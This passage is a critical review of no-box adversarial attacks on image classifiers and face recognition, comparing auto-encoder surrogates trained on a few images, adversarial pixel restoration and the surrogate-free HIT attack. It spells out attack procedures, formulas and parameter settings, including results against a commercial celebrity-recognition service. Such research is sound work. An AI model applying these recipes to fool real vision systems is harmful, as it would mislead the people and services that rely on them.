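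The auto-encoder did worse than the full-data ResNet-50 surrogate at both budgets on only one victim, ResNet-152, which is a deeper version of ResNet-50. This fits the general finding that transfer depends on how similar two models are. ResNet-50 has an advantage against victims with similar architectures, and none of the victims closely resembles an auto-encoder that outputs images. Part of the apparent parity therefore comes from using ResNet-50 as the only full-data surrogate and from the mix of victims.

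### Visible noise, error bars and smaller budgets

Three of the paper's four reviewers at NeurIPS 2020, a machine-learning conference, commented on the noise budget. One asked whether people would notice the noise at 0.1. Another thought they probably would at both 0.1 and 0.08, and warned that this would make Li and colleagues' experiment less valid. The third pointed to the sharp drop in performance between the two budgets. Visibility matters because an attacker who is free to change an image visibly has easier ways to defeat a classifier, such as covering the object.

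In reply, they accepted that changes of 0.1 may be perceptible on some images and supplied results for 0.03. At that budget, average victim accuracy was 77.54% against the prototypical attack and 84.33% against the attack using an ordinary classifier trained on the same few images. The prototypical attack was still the stronger of the two, but it was much weaker than at 0.1. The minimum loss in accuracy, as a share of the images the victims had initially labelled correctly, fell from 64.3% at 0.1 to 50.8% at 0.08 and 11.4% at 0.03. They gave no figure for the full-data surrogate at 0.03.

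The reviewer who had asked for results at the smaller budget was satisfied with the reply and raised the paper's score to 7, but still wanted to see more attacked images at different budgets. The chair, summarising the reviews, also asked Li and colleagues for examples at several magnitudes. Their published supplement has one figure of attacked images and mentions visual artefacts only at 0.1. It omits the results for 0.03, so a reader of the published paper would not learn how weak the attack becomes when the noise is harder to see.

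An equal pixel budget also doesn't guarantee equal visibility. Li and colleagues describe their attacked images as perceptually very different from those made with the full-data surrogate, and they mention the moiré-like patterns only in their own. They report no test with human viewers, so it is unclear which attack people would notice first at a given budget.

The reply also gave standard deviations over repeated training, after a reviewer complained that error bars were missing. For the prototypical attack with 20 decoders, they ranged from 1.70 points on MobileNet v2 to 4.22 on PNASNet. On DenseNet, SENet and WRN, the deviations were 2.60, 3.29 and 3.39 points, at least twice the attack's lead on each victim at 0.1, so those three results are better read as ties. The leads on Inception v3, MobileNet v2 and VGG-19 were all more than three times the deviation and are much more reliable.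 The reply gave no deviations for the full-data attack, and the number of repetitions is unknown. These figures are not in the supplement either.

The same reviewer asked whether the results would hold under another measure of distance. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values, so a limit on it restricts the total change but lets a few pixels change a lot. Li and colleagues found that, under the same L2 limit, the prototypical attack reduced average victim accuracy to 59.48%, compared with 81.37% for the ordinary small-data classifier. The advantage over ordinary training therefore does not depend on limiting the change to each pixel.

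The figure of 59.48% in the L2 experiment was reported without the perturbation limit, so it is little evidence of how strong the attack is. In *An Intermediate-level Attack Framework on The Basis of Linear Regression*, plain I-FGSM with a ResNet-50 surrogate had a success rate of 26.16% at an L2 limit of 5 and 68.27% at a limit of 15. The L2 experiment also had no full-data surrogate, so it can't show whether the attack matches transfer from a fully trained model.

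### The missing attack stage

The most serious weakness of the comparison is probably how the full-data surrogate was attacked, though none of the four reviewers objected to it. Li and colleagues used 200 steps of I-FGSM and 100 of ILA on their auto-encoders, but 300 steps of plain I-FGSM on the ResNet-50, so both the surrogate and the attack method changed. To separate the two effects, they would have needed to run ILA on the ResNet-50 as well, or plain I-FGSM on the auto-encoders, and they report neither.

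Li, Guo and Chen (2020), in *Yet Another Intermediate-Level Attack*, treat ILA as an additional stage for attacks on ordinary classifiers and propose a stronger version of it. Their no-box paper cites this work, so they certainly could have added such a stage to an attack on an ordinary classifier.

The same work partly supports the baseline. In one experiment, Li and colleagues took a VGG-19 and a wide ResNet, both fully trained on CIFAR-100 (small images in 100 classes), and attacked each with perturbations made on the other, using a budget of 0.03 and 3,000 images that both models classified correctly. Without ILA, more steps of I-FGSM improved transfer, so 300 steps was a sensible choice for a plain attack. With ILA, a guide of about ten steps worked best, and longer guides did worse, probably because they fitted the surrogate too closely. If this also holds for auto-encoders, a guide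 shorter than the 200 steps used could have made the no-box attack somewhat stronger.

The best evidence of what ILA would have added comes from a later paper by a group that includes Li, Guo and Chen, *An Intermediate-level Attack Framework on The Basis of Linear Regression*. It also uses a ResNet-50 as the surrogate, and its ten victims include all eight architectures from the no-box experiment. Averaged over the ten victims, adding ILA to I-FGSM raised the success rate from 48.35% to 87.45% at a budget of 16/255, and from 27.46% to 60.02% at 8/255. At 4/255, I-FGSM with ILA succeeded on 27.32% of images, almost the same as plain I-FGSM at 8/255.

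The next table compares these 2022 experiments with the no-box experiments of 2020. The 2022 figures are averages over the eight shared architectures, calculated from the published results. The 2020 figures are 100 minus average victim accuracy.

| Surrogate and attack | Year | About 8/255 | 16/255 | 20.4/255 (0.08) | 25.5/255 (0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypical auto-encoder, I-FGSM and ILA | 2020 | 22.46% | – | 56.89% | 68.74% |
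| ResNet-50, plain I-FGSM | 2020 | – | – | 60.76% | 63.74% |
| ResNet-50, plain I-FGSM | 2022 | 26.65% | 47.18% | – | – |
| ResNet-50, I-FGSM and ILA | 2022 | 58.68% | 86.72% | – | – |

(The figure of 22.46% is for a budget of 0.03, or 7.65/255.)

The two sets of experiments used different images, so small differences aren't very informative. The 2020 figures also include the 12.45% of images that the victims mislabelled without any attack, which makes those attacks look stronger than they were. Even so, the ResNet-50 with ILA did 18 points better at 16/255 than the auto-encoder at 25.5/255. At about 8/255, it succeeded more than two and a half times as often.

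There is no published success rate for the auto-encoder at the usual budget of 16/255. Linear interpolation between its results at 0.03 and 0.08 gives about 45%, close to the 47.18% for a ResNet-50 with plain I-FGSM. This rough estimate suggests that an auto-encoder trained on twenty images may do about as well with a good attack method as a fully trained model does with a basic one. If both used the same second stage, the fully trained model would probably be about 40 points ahead.

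The table may also explain the reversal between 0.1 and 0.08. Plain I-FGSM from a ResNet-50 gained 20.53 points when the budget doubled from 8/255 to 16/255, but only 2.98 between 20.4/255 and 25.5/255. It seems to level off at a success rate not far above 60%, perhaps because the extra changes increasingly fit only the ResNet-50. The auto-encoder overtook it because it was still gaining quickly. The auto-encoder might not have led at any budget if the baseline had used a method that kept improving.

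### What a full-data surrogate can do today

I-FGSM was already a weak choice for a transfer attack in 2020, and the range of results from fully trained surrogates is wide. Zhang and colleagues tested four surrogates with several refinements of I-FGSM at 16/255. MI-FGSM adds momentum, so each step also depends on the directions of earlier steps and the attack is less likely to follow quirks of the surrogate at one point. DI²-FGSM randomly resizes and pads the image before it computes the gradient. PI-FGSM takes larger steps and passes whatever exceeds the budget on to neighbouring pixels. PI-MI-DI²-FGSM combines all three. The average success rates on the nine models other than the surrogate were:

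| Surrogate | MI-FGSM | DI²-FGSM | PI-FGSM | PI-MI-DI²-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 42.60% | 32.41% | 51.66% | 66.08% |
| Inception v3 | 43.82% | 29.16% | 51.12% | 65.33% |
| ResNet-152 | 63.79% | 65.44% | 66.50% | 88.84% |
| DenseNet | 65.43% | 58.77% | 67.09% | 86.07% |

For every surrogate, the combined method's success rate was at least 20 points higher than MI-FGSM's. The gap between the best and worst surrogates was about 16 points with PI-FGSM and more than 20 with each of the other methods. Success rates for transfer from a fully trained model therefore ranged from 29% to 89% in this experiment alone, so an auto-encoder could match some of these attacks and fall far short of others. On each of the seven other victim architectures in Li and colleagues' test, the combined attack from ResNet-152 at 16/255 had a higher success rate than the prototypical attack at 0.1. Zhang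 and colleagues used only images that every model had classified correctly, so prior mistakes do not inflate their figures.

Newer methods have raised the standard further. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, reviewed more than a hundred transfer attacks and tested them under common settings. Most of the attacks on a single surrogate used a ResNet-50, and the budget was 16/255. The test set had 1,000 images, and untargeted attacks ran for ten steps. Their overall averages include the surrogate itself and several defended models, so the success rates on three standard classifiers are more useful here:

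| Attack from a ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | MobileNet v2 | Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 36.5% | 33.6% | 17.7% |
| MI-FGSM | 57.9% | 53.4% | 37.4% |
| ILA | 68.7% | 64.6% | 33.4% |
| L2T | 95.1% | 94.2% | 90.7% |
| MEF | 95.3% | 94.1% | 91.4% |
| OPS | 98.8% | 98.6% | 98.7% |

At each step, L2T searches for the combination of image transformations that most improves the attack. MEF looks for perturbations that still work after small further changes, on the theory that such perturbations depend less on the exact surrogate. OPS combines image transformations with random perturbations when computing gradients. I-FGSM, the method in Li and colleagues' full-data baseline, had the lowest overall average of the 27 gradient-based attacks in the benchmark. It fooled the surrogate, a ResNet-50, on 99.6% of images, which Wang and colleagues take as a sign of overfitting to it.

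ILA's success rates are much lower here than in the 2022 experiments, where the same method from a ResNet-50 reached 91.86% on MobileNet v2 at the same budget. Plain I-FGSM was also lower, at 33.6% compared with 58.92%. The number of steps, the images and the exact model weights may all contribute. Wang and colleagues note that newer ResNet weights from a widely used software library are harder to attack, and they recommend testing on those.

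This weakens one of the comparisons above. The auto-encoder's success rates at a budget of 0.1 were 83.66% on MobileNet v2 and 66.32% on Inception v3. In the 2026 benchmark, ILA does not reach these rates at 16/255, but L2T, MEF and OPS all exceed them at that budget, which is less than two thirds of the auto-encoder's.

Some of these refinements might also strengthen attacks crafted on an auto-encoder. In 2020, replacing ILA with another method improved the prototypical attack by only 2.44 points, but Li and colleagues tried few alternatives, and most of the newer methods did not yet exist. A fair comparison today would use the best available method for each surrogate and test several budgets. The size of the current gap is therefore uncertain, although auto-encoder attacks would have to improve a lot to match a full-data attack that succeeds on more than 90% of images at 16/255.

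Weak baselines are common in this field. Wang and colleagues found that several attacks do not outperform the earlier method VMI-FGSM, which they attribute to unfair comparisons. They advise researchers to compare attacks within the same category, report how much computation each attack uses, and save the attacked images as ordinary files before testing. Ordinary image files store whole numbers, so a change of 25.5 levels, the limit Li and colleagues set, has to become 25 or 26, though this should hardly affect the results.

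The full-data baseline of 2020 was unusually strong, however, because the ResNet-50 shared its training photographs and all 1,000 categories with every victim. *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting* (2025) argues that the usual way of evaluating transfer attacks relies on an assumption that violates the black-box setting. It proposes tests that avoid prior knowledge about the victim and examines how training data and the number of classes affect an attack. An attacker who could find only a model trained on other data might do worse, and the auto-encoder would then compare more favorably, but the ImageNet experiment did not test this case.

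### Ten photographs of faces

Li and colleagues also compared their attacks with transfer from a fully trained model in face recognition. They had even fewer images here, training each surrogate on ten photographs of two people. Because there were so few possible prototypes, they used five decoders instead of 20.

The first test was on *verification*, where a system decides whether two photographs show the same person. The system reports a match if the cosine of the angle between the photographs' codes is above a chosen threshold.

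Li and colleagues adapted the attack to this use of angles. Let u(x) be the auto-encoder's internal features for a photograph x, taken from a layer shortly before the output. Let a be the positive prototype and b a negative one. With one negative prototype, the adversarial loss is

−log p = log( 1 + exp( λ[cos(u(x), u(b)) − cos(u(x), u(a))] ) )

where cos is the cosine of the angle between two sets of features. The attack raises the loss by turning the features of the photograph away from a and towards b. A cosine lies between −1 and 1, so with λ = 1 the loss can only range from 0.13 to 2.13. The squared distances in the ImageNet attack have no such fixed range. I-FGSM uses only the sign of the gradient, however, so the narrow range does not make its steps smaller.

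Li and colleagues attacked two open-source face recognition systems, FaceNet and CosFace, with a perturbation budget of 0.1. They used 2,110 photographs of more than 400 people from Labeled Faces in the Wild, a public collection, and checked that neither system had been trained on any of them. They report the results as ROC curves, which show how many true and false matches a system accepts as the threshold changes. A stronger attack worsens the trade-off between the two.

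On FaceNet, the prototypical surrogate with five decoders produced the strongest attack, ahead of the full-data surrogate. Li and colleagues do not claim this for CosFace. They give curves without summary numbers, and a reviewer asked for error bars on these results, so the size and reliability of the FaceNet difference are hard to judge. Rotation worked best among the training tasks that use no labels. The jigsaw models failed to learn, which Li and colleagues attribute partly to the puzzle distorting the structure of a face.

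The second test used a commercial service from the company Clarifai that names the celebrity in a photograph. This is closer to a real no-box attack, because outsiders do not know the service's model or its training data. The full-data surrogate was ArcFace, a face-recognition model trained on millions of images. The service named every celebrity correctly before the attack, so there is no need to correct for earlier mistakes:

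| Surrogate | Training images | Clarifai accuracy, budget 0.1 | Clarifai accuracy, budget 0.08 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypical auto-encoder | 10 | 15.40% | 33.67% |
| ArcFace | Millions | 14.29% | 21.85% |

At a perturbation budget of 0.1, the two attacks were 1.11 points apart. At 0.08, the gap grew to 11.82 points, because the smaller budget weakened the auto-encoder attack by 18.27 points and the ArcFace attack by 7.56. The paper's abstract gives only the 15.40% figure and describes the attack as on par with ArcFace, which is accurate only for the larger budget.

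## How few images are enough, and must they be labelled or from the same domain?

Li and colleagues chose the limit of twenty images, and their attack also works with fewer. They trained surrogates on ten images and on two, and report that all their training tasks still performed "reasonably well" against the ImageNet victims. They give these results in a plot without a table, so it is hard to say exactly how much less effective the attack becomes when going from twenty images to two.

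The prototypical surrogates improved with more images and kept improving beyond twenty, partly because prototypical training differs from plain reconstruction only when a class has more than one image. If the attacker has just one goldfish photograph and one bus photograph, each is the only possible prototype for its class, so the network only has to output the image it received. Extra decoders then add nothing because they all have the same target.

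The rotation and jigsaw surrogates seemed to do better with fewer images. Li and colleagues put this down to faster convergence, since they capped training at 15,000 iterations. That is plausible, because going from two images to twenty raises the number of distinct inputs from 8 to 80 for rotation (four orientations per image) and from 48 to 480 for the jigsaw (24 arrangements per image). But slow convergence may not be the only reason. In *Adversarial Pixel Restoration as a Pretext Task for Transferable Perturbations*, Malik, Kunhimon and colleagues (2022) found that longer training improved their own method but not Li and colleagues'.

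Using fewer images per surrogate also means training more surrogates, because each one serves only the images in its own small set. Attacking 5,000 images takes 250 auto-encoders with twenty images each, or 2,500 with two. At up to 15,000 iterations per auto-encoder, the total is at most 3.75 million iterations with sets of twenty and 37.5 million with sets of two. An attacker who wants to alter only one image needs one surrogate either way.

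### Adversarial pixel restoration

With so few images, the main obstacle is still memorisation. Malik and colleagues tried to reduce it by applying *adversarial training* to the attacker's auto-encoder. Developers normally use this technique as a defence, attacking their own model during training and teaching it to give the right answer anyway. Malik and colleagues also chose it because of earlier evidence that classifiers with slight resistance to attack make better surrogates.

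Let F be the auto-encoder, θ its weights and T a rotation or a shuffling of tiles. In outline, training solves

min over θ of the average over x of [ max ‖F(T(x′)) − x‖² ], where ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε

The inner part looks for the small change to the image that makes the network restore it worst. The outer part adjusts the weights so that even this altered image comes back clean and in order. The inner budget ε is 2/255, far smaller than the 0.1 that the finished attack later uses against the victims. Each training iteration runs as follows:

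1. Draw a training image x at random and make a copy, x′.
2. Transform the copy, run it through the network and measure the restoration error, L_max = ‖F(T(x′)) − x‖².
3. Move every pixel value one step in the direction that raises this error: x′ = x + δ · sign(∇L_max), with δ = 2/255.
4. Clip x′ so that no value is more than ε from the original.
5. Run both T(x) and T(x′) through the network and calculate the training loss, L_min.
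6. Adjust the weights to lower L_min, then start again with another image.

With the default settings, the clipping in step 4 has no effect because the single step is exactly as large as the budget. A pixel value of 0.500 becomes 0.508 or 0.492. Unlike the written algorithm, the published pseudocode perturbs the image after the rotation or shuffle. The order makes no difference for these transformations because they only move pixels around, and the sign of each pixel's gradient moves with the pixel.

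The training loss has two parts:

L_out = ‖F(T(x′)) − x‖² + ‖F(T(x)) − x‖²

L_feature = ‖Enc(T(x′)) − Enc(T(x))‖²

L_min = L_out + λ · L_feature, with λ = 1

The output loss trains the network to restore the original image from both the perturbed and unperturbed versions, and the feature loss trains the encoder to give both versions nearly the same code. An encoder that has memorised a photograph by a faint accidental detail will do badly, since the perturbation can alter that detail. The perturbation also depends on the current weights, so the same twenty photographs keep producing new inputs as training continues.

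Malik and colleagues plotted how the restoration error changes as the weights move away from their trained values in random directions. The error rose more gently than it did for Li and colleagues' auto-encoders, and Malik and colleagues take this as a sign that their network generalises better. The plots are consistent with that interpretation but don't show that the flatter error surface causes the better transfer.

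The method also works with labelled images if the prototype of x's class replaces x as the target, both in the inner attack and in training. Without labels, the finished attack maximises the restoration error, ‖F(T(x′)) − x‖², within the attacker's full pixel budget. The attacker therefore doesn't need negative examples from another class, which are all that Li and colleagues' rotation and jigsaw attacks still use labels for.

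The gradient of the new loss is proportional to the restoration error, so in theory, if the network restored a photograph perfectly, the gradient would be zero and the attack could not change the image. But a real network always leaves some error, and even a small gradient is enough because I-FGSM uses only its sign.

### Results on seven classifiers

Malik and colleagues repeated Li and colleagues' ImageNet test with the same number of training images and iterations, although each iteration involves more computation. They attacked seven of the eight victims, leaving out PNASNet. PNASNet was the hardest victim to fool, so their average accuracies under attack are lower than the eight-victim averages given earlier for the same attacks. The table uses only the seven shared victims, whose average accuracy before any attack was 87.14%.

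| Surrogate | Training | Victim accuracy, budget 0.1 | Victim accuracy, budget 0.08 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw | Li and colleagues | 43.71% | 52.13% |
| Jigsaw | Adversarial pixel restoration | 24.81% | 39.14% |
| Rotation | Li and colleagues | 43.27% | 51.39% |
| Rotation | Adversarial pixel restoration | 26.87% | 40.37% |
| Prototypical | Li and colleagues | 29.29% | 41.05% |
| Prototypical | Adversarial pixel restoration | 22.84% | 35.94% |
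| Full-data ResNet-50 | 1.2 million images | 34.03% | 37.00% |

(The averages for the full-data ResNet-50 are calculated from Li and colleagues' results for individual victims.)

Labels matter much less than the earlier results suggested. At a budget of 0.1, the prototypical surrogate beat the jigsaw surrogate by 14.42 points under Li and colleagues' training, but by only 1.97 points under adversarial pixel restoration. At 0.08, its lead shrank from 11.08 points to 3.20. Both of the new label-free attacks also beat the old labelled one at both budgets, so an attacker with twenty unlabelled photographs can do at least as well as Li and colleagues did with twenty labelled ones.

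It is less clear how much of the gain comes from adversarial training. In their abstract, Malik and colleagues credit the training approach with the 16.4-point improvement for rotation. But for rotation and jigsaw, they changed both the training and the loss that the attack maximises, and they compared their results with Li and colleagues' published figures. They report no test of the new attack loss on the old surrogates. Only the prototypical comparison keeps the attack the same, with gains of 6.45 points at 0.1 and 5.11 at 0.08.

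At 0.1, the new prototypical attack was stronger than transfer from the full-data ResNet-50 on all seven victims. The label-free jigsaw attack was stronger on six and less than a point weaker on ResNet-152. At 0.08, the new prototypical attack was again slightly stronger on average, with victim accuracy of 35.94% against 37.00% for the full-data surrogate, whereas Li and colleagues' own version had been weaker than that surrogate. This advantage comes from Inception v3, where accuracy was 31.96% under the new attack and 53.58% under the full-data attack. Without Inception v3, average accuracy is 36.61% under the new attack and 34.23% under the full-data attack, which was stronger on five of the seven victims.

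These comparisons use the same weak full-data baseline described earlier. The new attacks still depend on a large perturbation budget. Reducing it from 0.1 to 0.08 raised victim accuracy by 13.10 points for the prototypical version and 14.33 for the jigsaw version, compared with 2.97 for the full-data surrogate. Malik and colleagues give no results below 0.08, so their method's performance at the usual 16/255 is unknown.

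### A little robustness, but not too much

Malik and colleagues varied the inner budget and the loss terms, again with twenty images per surrogate and a final attack budget of 0.1:

| Training | Jigsaw | Rotation | Prototypical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method, inner budget 2/255 | 24.81% | 26.87% | 22.84% |
| Inner budget 4/255 | 27.77% | 27.86% | 22.30% |
| Inner budget 8/255 | 35.94% | 34.01% | 24.04% |
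| Inner budget 2/255, no feature loss | 27.13% | 29.62% | 23.98% |

A larger inner budget makes the auto-encoder more resistant to change, which eventually makes it a worse surrogate. Malik and colleagues explain that the loss surface becomes so smooth that the attack can hardly raise the restoration error. Raising the budget from 2/255 to 8/255 weakens the jigsaw surrogate's attack by more than eleven points. The prototypical surrogate is much less sensitive to the budget and performs best, by a small margin, at 4/255. Malik and colleagues tested nothing smaller than 2/255, so the best value for the label-free surrogates could be lower.

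Using several steps in the inner attack instead of one did not help either, and often made the final attack much weaker. The version of the training that needs the least compute is therefore also the most effective.

The feature loss contributes 2.32 points for jigsaw, 2.75 for rotation and 1.14 for the prototypical surrogate. These figures were calculated by subtracting the accuracies in the paper's table, because the differences printed there do not match them. Most of the improvement over Li and colleagues must therefore come from the adversarial inputs, the new attack loss or both.

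Malik and colleagues also varied the number of training images and found that their method still works with two. More images improved it considerably and widened its lead over the older training. Li and colleagues had seen the opposite trend for their rotation and jigsaw surrogates. If memorisation, rather than slow convergence, held the older surrogates back, a method that reduces memorisation should make better use of additional images.

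### Training on paintings and comics

All these surrogates learned from photographs of the kind the victim classifies, including the photograph being attacked. Malik and colleagues also tested whether the training images have to come from the same domain. They trained a single auto-encoder for 50 passes through one of three unlabelled collections: 40,000 everyday photographs from the public COCO dataset, 79,000 paintings, or 50,000 images from comics. They then used it to attack the ImageNet photographs. The averages below are for convolutional victims at a budget of 0.08 and include the surrogates trained on twenty images for comparison.

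| Training images | Rotation, Li and colleagues' training | Rotation, adversarial pixel restoration | Jigsaw, Li and colleagues' training | Jigsaw, adversarial pixel restoration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 ImageNet photographs per surrogate | 51.39% | 40.37% | 52.13% | 39.14% |
| COCO | 38.47% | 35.72% | 51.75% | 43.60% |
| Paintings | 36.81% | 30.48% | 51.56% | 44.42% |
| Comics | 62.46% | 39.16% | 69.89% | 52.65% |

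The strongest attack used a surrogate trained on paintings with the rotation task. Victims were 6.52 points less accurate under this attack than under one using Li and colleagues' full-data ResNet-50 at the same budget. Even without adversarial training, the surrogate trained on paintings matched the ResNet-50. An attacker therefore doesn't need photographs, labels or any image of the victim's categories to train a useful surrogate.

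Training on paintings relaxes the domain requirement but still takes many images. The collection has about 79,000 paintings, almost 4,000 times as many images as one of the small training sets, and no experiment covers an attacker with only twenty paintings. Malik and colleagues describe their attacker as having "few unannotated or cross-domain samples", and the "or" matters because they tested few images and images from another domain separately. An attacker who trains on 79,000 images is outside the few-image setting as defined here, although public collections of paintings are easy to download.

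The number of images and their domain also changed together, so their effects are hard to separate. Paintings worked better than COCO images on the rotation task, but there were also about twice as many of them. On that task, tens of thousands of images made up for the change of domain and for not training on the attacked image. They did not make up for it on the jigsaw task with adversarial pixel restoration, where every large collection did worse than twenty ImageNet photographs.

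The experiment does show that a surrogate can produce effective perturbations for ImageNet photographs it never saw in training, so one auto-encoder can replace 250. Because the label-free loss doesn't use classes, the attack can also target tasks other than classification. With the rotation surrogate trained on paintings, it reduced the mean average precision of the object detector DETR from 39.7 to 11.9.

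Adversarial training probably changes which features the auto-encoder learns, as well as limiting memorisation. If it only limited memorisation, the gain should almost disappear on the large collections, because memorisation should be a much smaller problem with 40,000 images than with twenty. On COCO and paintings, the gain was between 2.75 and 8.15 points, compared with 11.02 and 12.99 with twenty photographs. On comics it was larger than with twenty photographs, at 23.30 points for rotation and 17.24 for jigsaw.

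### Newer surrogates

Recent attacks have mostly relaxed conditions other than the number of images. *Boosting Generative Adversarial Transferability with Self-supervised Vision Transformer Features* (2025) avoids the need for labels by attacking the internal features of vision transformers (a newer type of image network) that were trained without them. The attacker still needs those pre-trained networks and could not train them from twenty photographs. *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting* proposes blending images to prepare training data for surrogates when the victim's data is unavailable.

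*Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* (2026) describes an attack that can work with as few as 1,000 auxiliary images, which can come from a completely different domain. For example, the experiments use photographs of faces to attack classifiers of bird species. But the attacker also has access to the victim model, so the result does not show that 1,000 unrelated images would be enough in a no-box attack.

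Researchers still use the small auto-encoder, for example in Hurtik and Sochor's face experiments. Hurtik and Sochor list tiny surrogates as one of three current approaches to no-box attacks, alongside surrogates built on large pre-trained models and methods that alter an image's frequencies without training.

### Do adversarially trained surrogates transfer better?

Malik and colleagues chose a small inner budget based on the idea that slightly robust surrogates are better. Newer evidence from fully trained classifiers is mixed.

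*Defense That Attacks* supports the idea by comparing ordinary and adversarially trained versions of the same architectures. Its adversarial training used an inner budget of 2/255, the same as Malik and colleagues'. Four small surrogates of each type attacked eight larger, ordinarily trained victims with 2,000 images at a budget of 16/255. Average victim accuracy was 26.58% with the adversarially trained surrogates and 32.88% with the ordinary ones. The paper suggests that adversarial training shifts a network's attention from local texture to whole objects, which other networks also rely on. In a photograph of an ostrich, for example, the adversarially trained network responded mainly to the head, body and legs, and the ordinary one to feathers and patches of background.

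*Everywhere Attack* (2025) reports the same advantage for targeted attacks. Its robust surrogates were ResNets trained against extremely small perturbations, with an L2 limit of 0.01, and attacks made on them transferred significantly better than attacks made on normal surrogates.

In a larger study of nine attacks and 181 models, *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025) found the opposite for undefended victims. On ImageNet, these victims mislabelled 24.22% of images before any attack. Attacks from undefended surrogates raised the average to 57.43%, while attacks from three defended surrogates raised it only to 29.58–32.38%. Defended surrogates did better only against defended victims, and the advantage was small on average.

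The attack budget may explain part of the disagreement. Fenaux and colleagues used 4/255 on ImageNet, a quarter of the budget in *Defense That Attacks*. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) warns that tests at 16/255 can overestimate transfer because the distortion itself causes mistakes, so it adds tests at 4/255. If perturbations from robust surrogates must be larger to work, these surrogates would look good at a large budget and poor at a small one.

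How robust the surrogate is could matter too. Fenaux and colleagues took their defended models from RobustBench, a public ranking of models built to withstand attacks, and these may be more robust than a surrogate should be. With two of the three defended surrogates, an attack called LGV, which continues to train the surrogate at a high learning rate before using it, raised the error of undefended victims to about 55%. Fenaux and colleagues suspect that the extra training removes some of the surrogate's robustness, which would fit this explanation. But the least robust of the three surrogates had the lowest average success against undefended victims, so weaker robustness alone did not make a better surrogate.

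None of these studies tested auto-encoders trained on a few images, where adversarial training also serves to limit memorisation. Malik and colleagues' gains could therefore hold even if robust classifiers make poor surrogates at small budgets. But they measured those gains at budgets five to six times as large as Fenaux and colleagues', so it is unclear whether any of the advantage remains at 4/255.

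## Is a surrogate needed at all?

The auto-encoder attacks all compute gradients on a surrogate. Hybrid Image Transformation (HIT), by Zhang and colleagues, uses no surrogate, training images or gradients. It blurs the photograph, adds the fine detail of a drawn pattern of circles, and limits the change to the pixel budget. This is a strict no-box attack because the attacker needs only the photograph being altered. In the published tests, HIT fools ordinary ImageNet classifiers more often than attacks that use surrogates trained on twenty images.

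### Swapping the fine detail

A blurred copy of a photograph keeps the broad areas of colour, and subtracting it from the original leaves the fine detail, mostly edges and texture. Zhang and colleagues tested ten ImageNet classifiers on the blurred copies and the fine detail separately. With a light blur, the classifiers recognised nearly all the blurred copies. As the blur got heavier, they eventually did better on the fine detail alone, which can look mostly black to a person, than on the blurred copies.

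The researchers also examined how an early layer of Inception v3 responded to one photograph. About three quarters of the layer's feature maps, the grids that record where a layer detects something, responded more strongly to edges and texture than to plain areas. The researchers concluded that changing this fine detail would change the input to later layers and so could cause a wrong label.

The attack is a single formula:

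x′ = clip( x∗G + λ · (p − p∗G) )

Here x is the photograph, p is the drawn pattern and ∗G means blurring. The first term is the blurred photograph, and the bracketed term is the pattern's fine detail. The weight λ is 1 by default, and clipping keeps every pixel value within ε of the original.

G is a Gaussian blur, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood. The weight of a neighbour i columns and j rows away is proportional to exp(−(i² + j²)/2σ²). The grid of weights, called the *kernel*, is 4k + 1 pixels wide, and σ equals k. Zhang and colleagues use k = 4, so each average covers 17 by 17 pixels. A wider kernel removes coarser detail from the photograph and lets coarser parts of the pattern into the result.

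Writing h(x) for the fine detail x − x∗G makes the effect clearer:

x′ = x + clip( λ·h(p) − h(x) ), with the clip now between −ε and ε

The attack thus adds the pattern's detail and subtracts the photograph's. Suppose the budget lets each pixel change by at most 16 on the scale from 0 to 255. A hypothetical pixel in a plain area has the value 120 and a blurred value of 118, so its own detail is 2. If a light line of the pattern adds 90, the change is 90 − 2 = 88, which is clipped to 16, and the pixel ends at 136. If a dark line adds −90, the change is −90 − 2 = −92, which is clipped to −16, and the pixel ends at 104.

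A pixel on a sharp edge might have a value of 200 and a blurred value of 120, so its own detail is 80. If a light line in the pattern adds 50, the change is 50 − 80 = −30, which clipping limits to −16. The pixel ends at 184, darker than before, because removing the photograph's edge subtracts more than the pattern adds.

When Zhang and colleagues raised λ, the strength of the pattern, from 0.1 to 10, success rose until λ reached about 1, then stayed roughly level, declining slightly. They suggest that the classifiers' activation functions, which turn negative values into zero, may be partly responsible. Clipping is a simpler contributing reason, because most pixels already change by the full budget and a larger λ can alter only the direction of the change. A larger λ also makes the pattern override the subtraction of the photograph's own detail, which would fit the slight decline.

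### Which patterns work

Zhang and colleagues looked for a pattern with three properties: neighbouring pixels change together, the pattern repeats, and its lines are dense. To test the first property, they compared scattered random changes with striped noise, which changes every pixel in a row by the same amount. The striped noise always fooled the classifiers more often, and the gap grew with the number of pixels changed.

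For repetition, they shrank a set of concentric circles and tiled it across the image. These are the average success rates on ten classifiers at a budget of 16/255:

| Tiles | Tile width in pixels | Circles added to the original photograph | Circles added to the blurred photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 | 300 | 58.91% | 64.76% |
| 2 × 2 | 150 | 76.97% | 80.44% |
| 3 × 3 | 100 | 81.83% | 85.19% |
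| 4 × 4 | 75 | 83.43% | 87.40% |
| 5 × 5 | 60 | 84.41% | 88.45% |
| 6 × 6 | 50 | 84.72% | 88.67% |

Most of the gain comes from the first few repetitions. Removing the photograph's own detail adds between three and six points, so the drawn pattern accounts for most of the effect. The best tiling differs between victim models. PNASNet was most vulnerable to the 3 × 3 version, at 86.64%, compared with 82.12% for the 6 × 6 version.

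Density shows the same trend. Success rose quickly as Zhang and colleagues added circles, levelled off after eight and peaked at twelve, which became the default. They chose this setting using the same ten classifiers on which they then compared HIT with other attacks. A strict no-box attacker could not tune a pattern this way. Tuning probably helps little, however, since 4 × 4 tiles come within 1.3 points of 6 × 6.

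Circles did better than concentric squares or rhombuses. To find out why, the researchers measured the cosine similarity between the original and the attacked photograph's features at a layer halfway through each classifier. It averaged 0.687 for squares, 0.675 for rhombuses and 0.631 for circles, so circles changed the features most. The researchers did not explain why circles have this effect.

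The measure is less useful for predicting which classifiers will fail. SENet's features changed more than those of seven other models (its similarity was 0.561), yet it was the hardest to fool, at 70.31%.

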